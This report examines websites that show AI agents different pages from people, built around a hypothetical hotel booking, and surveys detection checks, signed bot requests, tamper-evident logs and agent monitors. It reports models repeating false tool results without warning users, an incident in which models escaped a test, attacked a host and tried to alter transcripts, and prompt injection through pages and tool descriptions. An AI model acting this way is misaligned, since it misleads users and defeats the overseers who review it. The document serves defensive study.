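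The researchers tested the three strongest of the models they ran on their own machines against all the traps. They tested GPT-5 against only the five most damaging traps because of cost. They reported results for the five challenges that the models had solved most often without traps.

Every model except Gemma-4 31B captured fewer flags when traps were present. GPT-OSS 120B was the worst affected, typically losing half to two-thirds of its successes when a trap pointed it towards a false goal or a tempting dead end. Even successful runs took longer, usually by about 20 steps and 2,000 tokens of reasoning. In one challenge, a fake error page raised Gemma's average from about 10 steps to nearly 50, though Gemma still captured the flag every time.

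The researchers also recorded which runs visited a decoy:

| Model | Runs that visited a decoy | Solved after visiting | Solved without visiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 57% | 87% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 47% | 28% | 65% |
| Gemma-4 31B | 39% | 70% | 92% |

DeepSeek visited decoys most often but did no worse as a result. GPT-OSS spent about 14 steps on them, compared with about four for the other two models. Golinelli and colleagues conclude that an agent can be robust without avoiding decoys if it leaves them quickly. The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because an agent that is already stuck may be more likely to try a decoy. The researchers also ran only five attempts per combination of model, challenge and trap, and did not compare the traps with harmless added text.

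These agents had two advantages over Mara's assistant. They could still find the true solution, and they learned from a separate service whether a flag was correct. If the assistant books the room at €180, it will take the confirmation from the hotel's website as success.

### Doubting a page, being right and acting on it

A model's doubt helps the user only if it is justified and the agent acts on it. Yang and colleagues found many cases in which the agent did not. In one experiment, agents ran code to solve arithmetic problems and received altered results. One version of Qwen3 repeated the false result in 355 runs and did not warn the user in any of them. Its reasoning mentioned some conflict or problem in 312 of those runs and contained the correct answer in 259.

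Some of those 312 remarks may have been about rounding or formatting, which the researchers also counted. But the 259 correct answers are hard to dismiss. Across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated false search results or code outputs included a warning to the user. Excluding one model that warned users unusually often, the figure was 1.5%.

Rousseau and colleagues found the same gap in a small search model called SpiqaDR. When every document was irrelevant, the model identified this in roughly 80 to 100% of the reasoning steps they sampled, yet it still gave a wrong answer in 52% of runs.

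Asking models to be careful helped a little. Telling six models to check conflicting results with further tool calls reduced how often they repeated false search results from 75.4% to 70.0%. Telling them to compare results with their own knowledge reduced it to 67.6%, but their accuracy when the results were true also fell, from 94.2% to 90.9%.

Research on whether models can recognise a test gives a rough idea of how often such doubts are right, since tests and cloaked pages are both arranged for the model. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of conversations and coding sessions, some from tests and some from real use. They scored each model by how often it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three main companies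 did best. In an earlier benchmark, Needham and colleagues (2025) reported 0.83 for the best model and 0.92 for people.

A model can score high and still raise many false alarms, because the score only measures how well it ranks the records. When Li and colleagues had six models judge real coding sessions, about half of the verdicts were "test". An assistant that judged websites this way would warn Mara about roughly half of the honest hotels. The models were also asked directly for a verdict, while an agent in the middle of a booking may never check whether the page is genuine.

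A model may also judge its situation correctly and still not act on that judgment. In a security exercise, a model told that its target is a real person might believe this and attack anyway. Similarly, an assistant might recognise that a hotel page is staged and still book the room. Li and colleagues tested only whether models could recognise a test, so their scores do not measure what the models would do next.

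### Whether stronger models will notice more

Stronger models will probably notice more. In Yang and colleagues' tests, larger models generally repeated fewer false results, and letting a model reason before answering helped in most cases. A stronger model also knows more facts, so a false page is more likely to contradict something it knows. Many current failures happen after the model has noticed a problem, so training could plausibly reduce them without making models better at noticing problems.

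Despite some progress, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 still repeated plausible false search results 49 to 59% of the time on a sample of 90 questions. When they had answered correctly without searching, they switched to the false answer in 33 to 40% of cases. None of the experiments described here included the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

Training models to resist false search results is also hard. Yang and colleagues tried several standard methods on three open models. The method that most consistently reduced acceptance of these results lowered it by less than five points, and it slightly reduced accuracy with true results.

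But even a more capable model can't detect a false page that is identical to an honest hotel's, because the page contains no clues. Even a real clue may be too weak to act on. Suppose one hotel in 1,000 cloaks, and every cloaking hotel quotes agents a price in the top fifth of the local range. A fifth of honest hotels also charge prices that high. Among 100,000 hotels, 100 cloaking hotels and 19,980 honest ones would quote a high price. An assistant that sees such a price has about one chance in 200 of being on a cloaked page, and a perfect reasoner with the same information would reach the same figure. The assistant should book the room if Mara is happy with the price.

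Better models will therefore make some deceptions less profitable. Pages that ask for a secret key, contradict themselves or list a price of €18,000 should fool fewer agents each year. Operators of cloaking sites can respond with smaller, more consistent lies. Even with the extra €30, the Harbour's price already looks ordinary for a hotel.

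## Obtaining an independent second view

If the €180 page contains no clue, Mara's assistant needs the version that the Harbour Hotel would send to a person. The assistant or its provider has to get that version before the booking goes through, without the hotel noticing that the same agent is asking again.

### A check before the booking

Chen and colleagues recommend that AI services which answer questions from web pages also fetch each page as a browser, and flag any text that only their own copy contains. For a booking, the check could work like this:

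1. The assistant notes the facts it is about to act on: the Harbour, a double room, Friday, €180.
2. A separate program opens the same address in an ordinary browser on another network, without the agent's name, signature or cookies.
3. The program looks for the price of the same room on the same night.
4. If the prices differ, it fetches the page again under each identity in turn, to see whether each price stays with the same kind of visitor.
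5. If they do, the assistant stops and tells Mara both prices.

The first step gives an agent an advantage over the search engines, which had to compare whole pages. The agent needs to compare only the few facts its decision depends on. The program should return only the prices to the assistant's model, because either copy could contain a prompt injection.

This is much quicker than PARALLAX's 18 requests. The assistant can run a single comparison fetch while it is still reading, and it needs the extra requests in step 4 only when something differs.

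The check works best on public pages that anyone can open from a link. TIME's server and SPLX's test sites sent their ordinary pages to clients that identified themselves as browsers, so fetching each page once more as a browser and comparing the two versions would have revealed the bank's advertisement and Natalie Carter's second résumé.

### The chance of reaching the human page

Let q be the chance that a cloaking site takes a second request for a person and sends it the human page. If the assistant's provider sends k independent requests, the chance that at least one of them gets the human page is 1 − (1 − q)^k:

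| q | One request | Three requests | Ten requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 27% | 65% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 66% | 97% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 97% | over 99.9% |

These figures assume that the requests are independent, and often they are not. Suppose the Harbour shows €180 to every visitor from a data centre, and the provider sends three browsers from the same data centre. If the first fails, the other two will fail for the same reason. When all the requests share the signal that gives them away, the chance stays at 30% however many the provider sends, because three cloaking sites in ten don't check that signal and repeating the request doesn't help with the other seven.

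A provider therefore gains more by varying the network and the browser than by sending more requests. Google Safe Browsing's crawlers had hundreds of network addresses but only two browser fingerprints, so a site that checked fingerprints had to recognise only those two. Raising q also takes fewer requests than raising k, since one request with a q of 66% is as good as three with a q of 30%. A provider could try to raise q by adapting how it presents itself to each site, as PhishParrot does for phishing pages.

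Nobody seems to have measured q for sites that cloak against agents. It is probably high for a site that checks only the User-Agent string and close to zero for one that identifies every browser in a data centre.

This affects how much two matching copies should reassure the assistant. Suppose the assistant estimates a 10% chance that a hotel cloaks. If three independent requests with q = 0.3 all return €180, that chance falls to about 4%. If the three requests share a giveaway signal, it falls only to about 7%.

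### False alarms over a whole task

Suppose a checker wrongly flags 1% of honest pages, close to PARALLAX's per-site rate. If the errors are independent, a task that covers 50 pages has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.99^50) of at least one false alarm. If the provider makes three comparisons per page, each with its own 1% chance of error, that chance rises to 78%.

To cut the chance of a false alarm from 40% to 5%, the checker would have to wrongly flag only about one page in a thousand. It is easier to check fewer pages. Mara's assistant might read 50 pages while comparing hotels, but perhaps only two of them determine what she pays. Checking only those two lowers the chance of a false alarm to 2%.

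The second client also affects the number of false alarms, because the more it differs from the first, the more innocent explanations there are for a different price. A browser in another country is harder to link to the assistant, but the hotel may legitimately charge a different rate there. The best comparison is a client that resembles Mara's own, with a home connection in her city and an ordinary browser.

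Her own laptop would be closer still. A cloud assistant could ask an extension on it to open the page in the background. This works only while the laptop is on, and it exposes her real browser to a page that nobody has checked.

### Tools that change only the name

Developers can already download programs that compare a site's responses to different clients. One such check, tirith_core's *cloaking.rs*, requests an address as Chrome, ClaudeBot, ChatGPT-User, PerplexityBot, Googlebot and curl, then compares each of the other copies with Chrome's. It removes scripts, styles and some security codes, adds up the lengths of the words that appear more often in one copy than in the other, and reports cloaking if the total is above 10.

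That threshold is low enough to catch the Harbour. Replacing "€150" with "€180" scores 12, because the program counts bytes and a euro sign takes three. But a new headline also scores more than 10, and the program requests each page only once under each name, so it cannot measure churn. It also ignores error codes and compares block pages as if they were ordinary pages. About a fifth of popular sites refuse a client that calls itself ChatGPT-User, and the program would report cloaking on most of them.

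The program's misses are harder to spot. All six requests come from the same network and the same software, which doesn't run scripts. A site that checks anything besides the name in the request can tell that the "Chrome" request comes from a bot and send it the agent's page. The copies then match, and the program finds no cloaking.

Zulwatha's *content-parity* (2026), the tool behind the 300-site test that Chen and colleagues cite, controls for ordinary changes in a page between visits. It fetches each page three times without a cryptographic signature and once with one, then discounts differences that also appear among the unsigned copies. Signed requests received different content on 9 of 239 comparable sites. Signing changed whether the site demanded a test such as a CAPTCHA on 3 of 265 sites, excluding a fourth case that did not recur on a repeat visit.

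These low figures measure how sites treat a signature from a developer few of them know. A site that singles out OpenAI's signature would not react to his. The tool also opens each page in a real browser and records that copy, but it omits the comparison with that copy, which would matter most to Mara.

### Copies from other sources

The assistant could also look for a copy that someone else has already made:

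| Source | Advantage | Weakness for a hotel price |
|---|---|---|
| Web archive | The site answered before the task began | The price is probably out of date |
| Search index | It covers a large part of the web | It rarely covers a particular night |
| Other users' browsers | They receive what people receive | Few people have looked at the same room and night |
| Booking site | The hotel does not run it | It may charge a different rate |

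Sites can recognise the crawlers that archives and search engines use, but a site that cloaks against agents usually shows these crawlers the same page it shows people. TIME did this with Googlebot, so comparing an agent's page with Google's copy would have exposed the advertisement.

Old copies are good enough for facts that change slowly. A month-old copy of Carter's résumé would have been useful, but room prices change too quickly for a copy that old to help.

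Comparing a crawler's copy with users' copies, as the earlier proposals suggested, would give an agent the best evidence, but the problems of privacy and false reports that Invernizzi and colleagues described would remain.

Sources outside the site's control are useful only if they do not get their information from the site. If ten booking sites all take their prices from the Harbour's data feed, they count as one source, because a false price in the feed would reach all ten.

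### Checking a link against an index

At least one company, OpenAI, already uses an independent index to protect its agents, though for a different purpose. *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a prompt injection can make an agent open an address containing private data, such as an attacker's domain followed by Mara's email address. The attacker can read her email address in the server's records, even if the page never appears on her screen.

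Before an agent opens an address automatically, OpenAI checks whether a separate crawler has already found that exact address on the public web. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, so an address it has found is unlikely to contain their secrets. If the crawler hasn't found the address, the agent has to try another site or the user gets a warning. OpenAI says the check covers navigation and bookmarks in the Atlas browser, and searches and navigation in Deep Research, its tool for longer investigations.

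OpenAI decided against relying on a list of trusted sites. Many trusted sites can forward a visitor to another address, so checking the first domain does not show where the agent will end up. A strict list would also produce frequent warnings, and people learn to click through those.

The check verifies only that an address was already public, not what the page contains, and OpenAI states that it does not guarantee trustworthy content. The index is independent of the user's conversation but may still depend on how the site treats bots. If a well-known page started cloaking this morning, its address would still pass. An honest hotel's price page could also trigger a warning, because an address that includes Mara's dates may well be missing from the index.

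An AI company could extend such an index by storing a summary of each page and comparing it with what the agent receives. This would provide a second view of slowly changing pages without a new request. But the crawler would have to avoid looking like an agent, or its copy might contain the same false text.

### Why several viewpoints work for certificates

Certificate authorities, which issue the certificates that websites use for encryption, already routinely compare answers from several networks. Before issuing a certificate, an authority has to confirm that the applicant controls the domain. It typically generates a random code, asks the applicant to publish it at a set address on the domain, and then fetches it.

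An attacker who diverts a certificate authority's traffic can answer its ownership check in the domain owner's place and get a certificate for that domain. Such diversions often affect only part of the internet, so authorities repeat the check from several distant networks and refuse the certificate if too many answers disagree. Let's Encrypt, a large free authority, began doing this in 2020, and industry rules made it compulsory for public authorities in 2025.

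The method suits this problem because the correct answer is the same everywhere and the authority knows it in advance, so there are no ordinary changes in content to allow for. The domain's real owner also wants the check to succeed, so an attacker must interfere from outside, on every route. The Harbour, by contrast, runs the server, where it receives every request, whatever its origin, and chooses each reply.

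Public certificate logs address a problem closer to cloaking. A certificate authority might issue a false certificate, by mistake or under pressure, and an attacker could then show it to only a few victims. Chrome and Safari therefore require certificates to appear in public logs, where domain owners can look for certificates they did not request.

A dishonest log operator could show the victim a list containing the false certificate and show the owner a list without it. To make this detectable, each log signs a short summary of its contents, calculated so that changing any entry changes the summary. Everyone should get the same summary for a log of a given length. If two people compare their signed summaries for the same length and find that they differ, the summaries prove that the operator presented different lists.

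A log has to be identical for everyone because it only records which certificates exist. A hotel's page can differ because the hotel translates the text for one guest, gives another a discount or has fewer rooms left after a booking, so two different copies do not prove dishonesty.

Some facts on a page could work more like log entries. A booking platform could require each hotel to publish one signed standard rate per room and night, and to list discounts separately. The assistant could then compare the €180 with the published rate, and any discrepancy would need an explanation. The Harbour has no reason to volunteer, so a platform or regulator with some power over hotels would have to require it.

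### Pages that do not allow a second fetch

Comparison fetches are least useful in signed-in sessions, where agents do their most important work. Suppose Mara is a member of the Harbour's loyalty scheme and the assistant has signed in to her account. A second browser without her cookies gets the public rate, so the prices may differ only because she is a member. If the provider copies her cookies into the second browser, the server can link that browser to the session in which it has already detected an agent. Using her account from two networks at once may also look like theft and get her locked out. A separate test account avoids some of these problems, but its discounts and history may not match hers.

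Some requests, such as form submissions, can change something on the server. By convention, a request that only asks for a page should not, so a comparison program should repeat only page requests. Even this is not completely safe, because some sites don't follow the convention. For example, opening a link from an email can confirm an address or use up a one-time login.

Checking with a second browser can itself cause a difference between the two views. Some booking sites hold a room for a few minutes once a visitor reaches the checkout. If the assistant is holding the last room at €150, the second browser will show the next price, €180, and the hotel will appear to be cloaking even though it is honest.

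A page can also change between the check and the booking. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. The Harbour could show everyone €150 on the room page and add €30 only at the agent's checkout, which the second browser never reaches. A similar gap arises if the provider checks one address and the site then redirects the agent to another.

A simple fix for reading tasks is to answer from the same saved copy that the program compared, without loading the page again. A purchase needs a fresh response from the server, so the assistant needs a limit that the hotel cannot change. For example, it could pay with a card number that declines any charge above €150.

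The extra page requests are less of an obstacle for a single booking than for a whole service. One comparison fetch per page would double an agent's requests, and running PARALLAX's full protocol on a 50-page task would take 900 requests. Websites would also have to handle this added traffic, and Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, puts the automated share of web requests at 57.4% already. A provider could reduce the load by checking a popular page once an hour and sharing the result among all its users, but that would not help with a price that only Mara has requested.

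### Signed requests

A comparison fetch works only if the site does not recognise the second client, but agent companies are making the first client easier to recognise. Web Bot Auth, a standard being drafted at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), lets a bot prove its identity by signing its requests.

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how an agent can sign its requests so that a site can verify them. The company behind the agent keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key at a web address. Each signed request carries that address, a signature made with the private key, and an expiry time, which Meunier and Major recommend setting no more than 24 hours ahead. The site fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed the request, but not whether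 the agent is honest or what it is allowed to do.

Several companies have started signing their agents' requests. Lee announced Cloudflare's first group of signed agents in *The age of agents* in August 2025: ChatGPT agent, Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* that Meta began signing some requests from its Muse agent around 12 October 2026, though few carry a signature yet.

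The main argument for signing is that it could give agents access to more sites. Many sites block unverified requests that use an agent's name but admit the verified fetcher the name belongs to, as Chen and colleagues found with Claude. Until now, verification has mostly depended on published network addresses, and Meunier and Major note that buying a dedicated block of these is expensive. A small developer can create a key for almost nothing, although each site still decides whether to trust it.

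In *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), Cloudflare also argues that sites need to know more about the people behind agents, because agents act as intermediaries that hide their users. If an order turns out to be fraudulent, a site that can identify only the agent must either accept the loss or block everyone who uses that agent.

Opponents expect sites to use signatures to block more than abusive bots. The digital rights group EFF argued in June 2026 that sites could block competitors, dissidents and anyone who had not paid, which would shut out researchers and archives. At the IETF's 124th meeting, an opponent of the proposal predicted in slides that companies would block their rivals and governments would block watchdogs. *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026) adds the concern that new bots will find it harder to get started if sites come to expect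 every bot to authenticate.

Much of this dispute is about blocking, but the same signature can also support cloaking. Meunier and Major include "Providing different content to bots" in a table of uses and note that a site only needs to recognise the agent's key address. Nottingham expects this use to be controversial when the bot's operator has not agreed to it. Some people think a site has a right to choose what it tells each audience, while others worry about the lack of transparency, especially on powerful sites. In one of his examples, which is close to the Harbour's case, some sites consider their prices commercially sensitive and don't want bots to have them.

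A signature would remove most of the risk for a hotel that wants to overcharge agents, because only someone with the agent company's key can produce it. The hotel could show €180 to signed requests and be confident that no ordinary visitor would see that price.

Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that Cloudflare's customers can use a newer, more precise identifier, the "Hashed User ID", to act on one account behind a shared agent. This is fairer than blocking every user of the agent because of one person's fraud. But a site could also use the identifier to show false prices to selected accounts and correct prices to the rest, including any accounts the agent's provider uses for testing.

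### Proving less

Other proposals would let a site limit bots without knowing which bot is making a request. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes that an outside organisation vet bots and give each one a credential. A bot can prove to a site that it holds one of these credentials without revealing which. The site can limit the number of requests per bot, but it can't use the credential to tell OpenAI's agent from other bots the organisation has vetted.

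This protects against only part of the problem. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that a site may still give bots in general different content from people, for instance if the organisation vets only bots. The Harbour could then charge every agent €180. Their system also gives up some useful controls, because a site can't keep a list of particular bots to block.

Mozilla (2026) proposes a system for both people and agents in which a service that already knows a user, such as one she subscribes to, issues tokens to her browser. The browser can exchange these tokens for a credential on other sites. The credential shows only that its holder has not exceeded the site's limit on requests. An agent could carry its user's credential, so the Harbour would learn that the request came from a customer in good standing, but not whether she was using an agent.

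Mozilla's design would also suit comparison fetches, because a site could not tell from the credential that two requests came from the same holder. The formula for k requests assumes this independence. Each extra request would still count towards the holder's limit, and the agent's network address and browser could still identify it. Both designs are early drafts, so their security is uncertain.

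### Whether an honest agent can send an undeclared request

If Mara's assistant signs its first request, its provider has to decide whether it can honestly send a second one that looks like an ordinary browser's. Web Bot Auth doesn't forbid this. Meunier and Major let each client choose whether to sign, and they stress that a site can't infer anything about the sender from a missing signature, not even whether it is a person.

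The User-Agent string names the client's software, so a simple download script that identifies itself as Chrome gives false information. Running Chrome itself makes the string accurate, and it also works better because some sites block scripts that imitate a browser.

An accurate name can still leave out something that the site wants to know. Many owners set rules for bots in robots.txt, and an undeclared request lets an agent avoid them, as Cloudflare accused Perplexity of doing. A provider could keep comparison fetches clearly separate from that practice by limiting them:

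- It checks only pages that the site has already served to the declared agent.
- It sends one or two requests, and deletes the copies once it has compared them.
- It does not solve CAPTCHAs, sign in or get around a block, which are limits that Chen and colleagues set for their own study.
- It announces publicly that it makes such checks, without marking the individual requests.

With these limits, it seems acceptable for an agent that otherwise identifies itself to check a page without doing so. The site loses very little, since it has already agreed to give the agent the page. Shops accept something similar from mystery shoppers, whose employers do not announce each visit.

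Site owners could still reasonably object. A hotel cannot tell a provider's check from a competitor collecting its prices, and the check is useful only because the hotel cannot tell them apart. If every AI company sent undeclared browsers, sites would probably make it harder for all unfamiliar browsers to get in, including those of people who protect their privacy.

An independent auditor could do some of this work, so that the agent's provider would not have to send undeclared requests. The provider would pass on the copy that its signed agent received, and the auditor would fetch the same page while presenting itself as a browser. Comparing the two copies could expose a site that cloaks for weeks, but it would probably be too slow for a booking that Mara wants to make now.

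Nottingham notes that a bot that sites cannot distinguish from a browser can probably still see what browsers see. That depends on sites still admitting browsers they know nothing about. Since 2022, Apple's devices have been able to give websites tokens that certify the device, and Google abandoned a more intrusive scheme in 2023. If hotels began to require proof of approved hardware, q would fall almost to zero for a browser in a data centre, and the provider would need real phones and laptops to see Mara's price.

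## How a human supervisor can check what the agent saw

If no check stops the booking, a person has to work out afterwards what went wrong. Reviewers usually open the page the agent cited and compare it with the agent's answer. If the site shows agents a different page from the one people see, the reviewer will see the ordinary page and probably blame the agent.

Suppose Mara complains to the company that makes her assistant, and Jonas, who works in support there, takes the case:

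1. On Tuesday at 10:02 the assistant opens the Harbour Hotel's page, receives a price of €180 and books the room. It sends Mara the price and a link to the page.
2. That evening Mara follows the link, sees the same room for €150 and complains.
3. On Wednesday Jonas opens the link from home and also sees €150.
4. He runs the assistant again. It reports €180, so he concludes that the model has a repeatable fault.
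5. A developer saves the page from her browser and turns it into a test, with €150 as the correct answer. She adds a line to the assistant's instructions about reading prices carefully, the assistant passes the test, and Jonas closes the case.

The assistant would have passed without the new line, because it never misread anything. Running it again misled Jonas because the hotel recognised it a second time. The next guest who uses the assistant will still pay €180.

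Jonas knew only that the assistant had reported €180 and that the page now showed €150. At least three explanations fit those facts:

| Price the assistant received | Price a person would have seen at 10:02 | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| €150 | €150 | The assistant misread the page |
| €180 | €180 | The hotel cut its price later |
| €180 | €150 | The hotel sent the two visitors different prices |

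Jonas could check whether the assistant misread the page by looking at a saved copy of what it received. To find out whether people got a different price, he would also need a copy that a person received at about the same time. If the prices differ, the reason might still be innocent, such as a different rate for another country.

Mara at least noticed a problem. In the attack Zychlinski demonstrated, the agent also completes the user's original task, so nobody has a reason to start a review.

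### What to save during the task

Investigators who collect web pages as evidence have a similar problem, because pages change and disappear. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), recommends that they save at least the web address, the source code and a dated image of the full page for use in court. It also recommends recording the collector's network address and any assumed identity, and checking the computer's clock against a time server.

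An agent could save much the same things automatically:

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Exact response, with headers | What the site sent the agent | What the site sent other visitors |
| Text or images passed to the model | What the model had to work with | Whether the site or the agent's software left something out |
| Screenshot | How the page looked in the agent's browser | How it looked in a person's browser |
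| Time | Which other copies are close enough to compare | Whether the price changed a minute later |
| Identity and vantage | How the agent appeared to the site | Which signal the site reacted to |
| Hash | That the saved file has not changed | Whether the file was genuine to begin with |

A supervisor needs separate records of the site's response and the model's input, because an agent's software often alters a page before the model receives it. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a design in which the model does not receive embedded content, such as advertisements, from sites unrelated to the task. A person watching the same tab would see more than the model, even if the site serves agents and people the same page.

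The identity should include the software and its version as well as the User-Agent string. Lane at first misjudged TIME's policy because the server treated two programs differently even though they used the same name.

A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if any character of the file does. A supervisor can check a saved page by computing its hash again and comparing the result with the original hash. The check is worthless if someone could have replaced both the page and its hash, so the company should store the hash with an outside service. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, explains that storing it this way shows the file existed by a certain time and has not changed since. It doesn't show that the content is true or that the recorder saved the real page.

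Agents may also tamper with records. Brömme cites an investigation of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators found attempts to fake, edit or delete parts of the transcripts. A recorder outside the agent's reach would make such tampering much harder.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder in which each entry contains the hash of the one before, so that removing or changing an entry breaks the chain. The recorder also publishes summary hashes on a public blockchain. In tests it detected every edit, deletion and reordering, and every attempt to show different histories to different people. It added about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per recorded event, so overhead is a weak reason not to keep such records. But it can't guarantee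 that it receives every event, or that entries are true if an attacker has already taken over the machine.

These records may still not convince the hotel, which could accuse the assistant's company of inventing the €180 page. The encrypted connection doesn't prove that the hotel sent the page, because both ends hold the same keys and the company could have produced the same record by itself. A similar record from an unrelated customer or auditor would be stronger evidence.

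### Why a later fetch is no substitute

Jonas could ask the assistant to open the page again and save the response this time. If it received €180 again, he would have useful evidence about Wednesday. If it received €150, he would learn little about Tuesday, because the hotel could have changed its price, stopped cloaking after the complaint, or failed to recognise the assistant.

When Chen and colleagues repeated their requests from a home internet connection, 81% of the alterations they had found under AI agents' names appeared again, compared with 90% on the campus network. A reviewer who relied on a later fetch from a home connection could therefore miss about one alteration in five, although some of the missing ones were probably false alarms.

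A hash doesn't help to compare an old copy with a new one either. Lane requested one TIME page four times under the same name, and its advertisement had a different tracking number each time, so the hashes would have differed. Jonas should use the hash to check that the saved file is intact and then compare the prices.

Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, calls running an agent again "a new experiment, not a reproduction". NovaFabric, an open-source recorder, can instead rerun an agent with saved results in place of live ones, and it stops if the new run departs from the recorded one. Replay of tool results in the current version still needs a proper evaluation, but the idea suits Jonas's case. He could give the model the response saved at 10:02 and then the page from his own browser. If the model reported €180 from the first and €150 from the second, he could stop looking for a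 fault in how it reads prices.

### Keeping records without keeping everything

A full record of an agent's work can contain its user's messages, bookings and account details, so the company has to limit who can read it and how long it is kept.

Bindschaedler and colleagues' method can encrypt each event with its own key. A company could then show an auditor the hotel page without revealing what else the assistant did for Mara that month.

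The system in *aiAuthZ* (2026) erases old content but keeps the chain of hashes, which can still be checked because it never depended on the encrypted content. After the content was erased, Jonas could still prove that the assistant had booked a room, but he could no longer read the price on the page. The company should therefore keep the content at least until the deadline for users to complain has passed.

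### The supervisor's own browser

The saved response shows what the assistant received. Mara's browser can supply the version people see, as Invernizzi and colleagues proposed for search engines, but it has to capture that version at about the same time as the assistant's request.

A good time for the supervisor to check is just before payment. Chrome's agent tries to pause before it completes a purchase, and either asks the user for permission or leaves the last step to them. If Mara's assistant included a link to the same room and date in its request, she could open it in her ordinary browser and see €150 before she paid €180. If she answered an hour later, the assistant should fetch the price again before continuing, because either price could be out of date.

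Chrome shows the agent's tab and a log of its steps, but the tab displays the page that the site sent to the agent, so watching it doesn't show whether a person would get the same page. Brave runs its agent in a separate browser profile, without the user's cookies or logins, so Mara could open the same address in her ordinary profile and compare the two tabs. Both would use her computer and home connection, but a difference might still come from her membership discount, so she should also try a private window.

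This check reveals some of her browsing. The Harbour will learn who she is anyway when she books, but an assistant comparing hotels may read 50 pages, and opening them all in her browser would reveal her home IP address to 50 sites she never chose to visit. Her copies of the pages could also contain account details. The comparison should therefore run on her laptop, cover only the pages that affect the decision, and report to the company only whether the prices match.

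An employer that supervises many agents has a harder problem, because collecting the pages its staff see also means monitoring what they browse. Checking pages from a supervisor's office computer is a poor substitute. If Jonas had opened the link at work, he would have connected from a network registered to an AI company, and the hotel might have sent him the €180 page. He would then have concluded that the price was genuine and that Mara had seen an old offer.

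### Monitors that read the page and monitors that do not

Software can review an agent's work while the task is still running, and companies have deployed two main designs.

One kind of monitor reads the same content as the agent. Chrome runs a classifier on every page its agent sees. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar scan in the company's programming agent, which checks web pages, files and other results before they reach the model. Both scans look for prompt injections, so they might well catch a page that demands a secret key. They would find nothing suspicious on the Harbour's page, which shows an ordinary room at €180. A monitor that checked the assistant's answer against that page would approve the answer, because the two agree.

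The other design withholds the page from the monitor, so instructions in the page's text cannot reach it directly. Chrome's User Alignment Critic, which Google Cloud describes as part of the browser's "auto browse" feature, is a separate model that receives only basic data about each action the agent proposes. It rejects actions that don't serve the user's goal.

Claude Code's second monitor gets the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds web pages and files from it because hostile text could arrive through them. It also withholds the agent's messages so the agent can't talk the monitor into a bad decision. Brave's checker is less isolated because it reads the agent's response along with the user's request. Brave acknowledges that a malicious page could shape that response to attack the checker.

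A monitor that never receives the page also has less information. If a user asks Claude Code to cancel a job without naming it, the monitor can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for better protection against prompt injection. In Mara's case, such a monitor would have her request for a double room on Friday and the assistant's attempt to pay €180 for one, so it would have no reason to block the payment. If she had asked for a room under €160, it could have blocked the payment without access to any page.

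In Anthropic's tests, this monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. The 17% figure is rough because the sample is small. Both miss rates are for actions that are dangerous in themselves, so they are a poor guide to how often a monitor would notice a false price.

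Either kind of monitor needs the result of a comparison fetch to catch the Harbour. The monitor that never sees pages could receive just the two prices.

### What people approve

An approval request gives Mara a last chance to stop the booking, but people usually approve such requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the program's permission requests. In a study the company commissioned, 1,053 paid testers were asked to approve a clearly dangerous command partway through their coding tasks. Only 13.6% refused, while Anthropic's automated monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

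The testers may have been careless because they had no projects of their own at risk. Anthropic also published the figures to support replacing most requests with its monitor. Still, the decline over a session suggests that people pay less attention when requests are frequent. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so people probably give more thought to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

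A request to pay €180 is harder to judge than a dangerous command, because nothing in it looks wrong. Mara would be more likely to stop it if the request also showed the €150 price found by a comparison fetch.

The request can also describe the action inaccurately. If the assistant's model writes the summary, a mistake or a prompt injection could put "Double room, €150" above a button that pays €180. The surrounding software should therefore copy the hotel, date and amount from the action itself, and refuse to run anything that differs from what Mara approved. Claude Code's monitor ignores the agent's descriptions of its actions for a similar reason.

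Brömme lists threats that records should help expose, including a mismatch between the approved action and the executed one. Bindschaedler and colleagues built a recorder that can store the request the person saw next to the command that ran. They recommend that each approval carry a cryptographic signature tied to one action, so that nobody can later attach the approval to a different action.

The agent and the user can also see different things before the agent does anything. Assistants can connect to outside tools, such as a calendar or a booking service, and each tool comes with a written description of what it does and how to use it. The model reads the whole description, while the user may see only a short label such as "Hotel search". The rest could include instructions to prefer certain hotels, or to pass on personal details that the search doesn't need. Like Jonas with the link,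 Mara would find nothing wrong with the label.

The user should be able to open a tool's full description, and the agent's records should include the version the model read, because the tool's maker may change the description after the user approves the tool. The software can store a hash of the approved version and ask for approval again when the description changes. But many changes will be harmless, and a user who is asked about every small update will probably approve them all.
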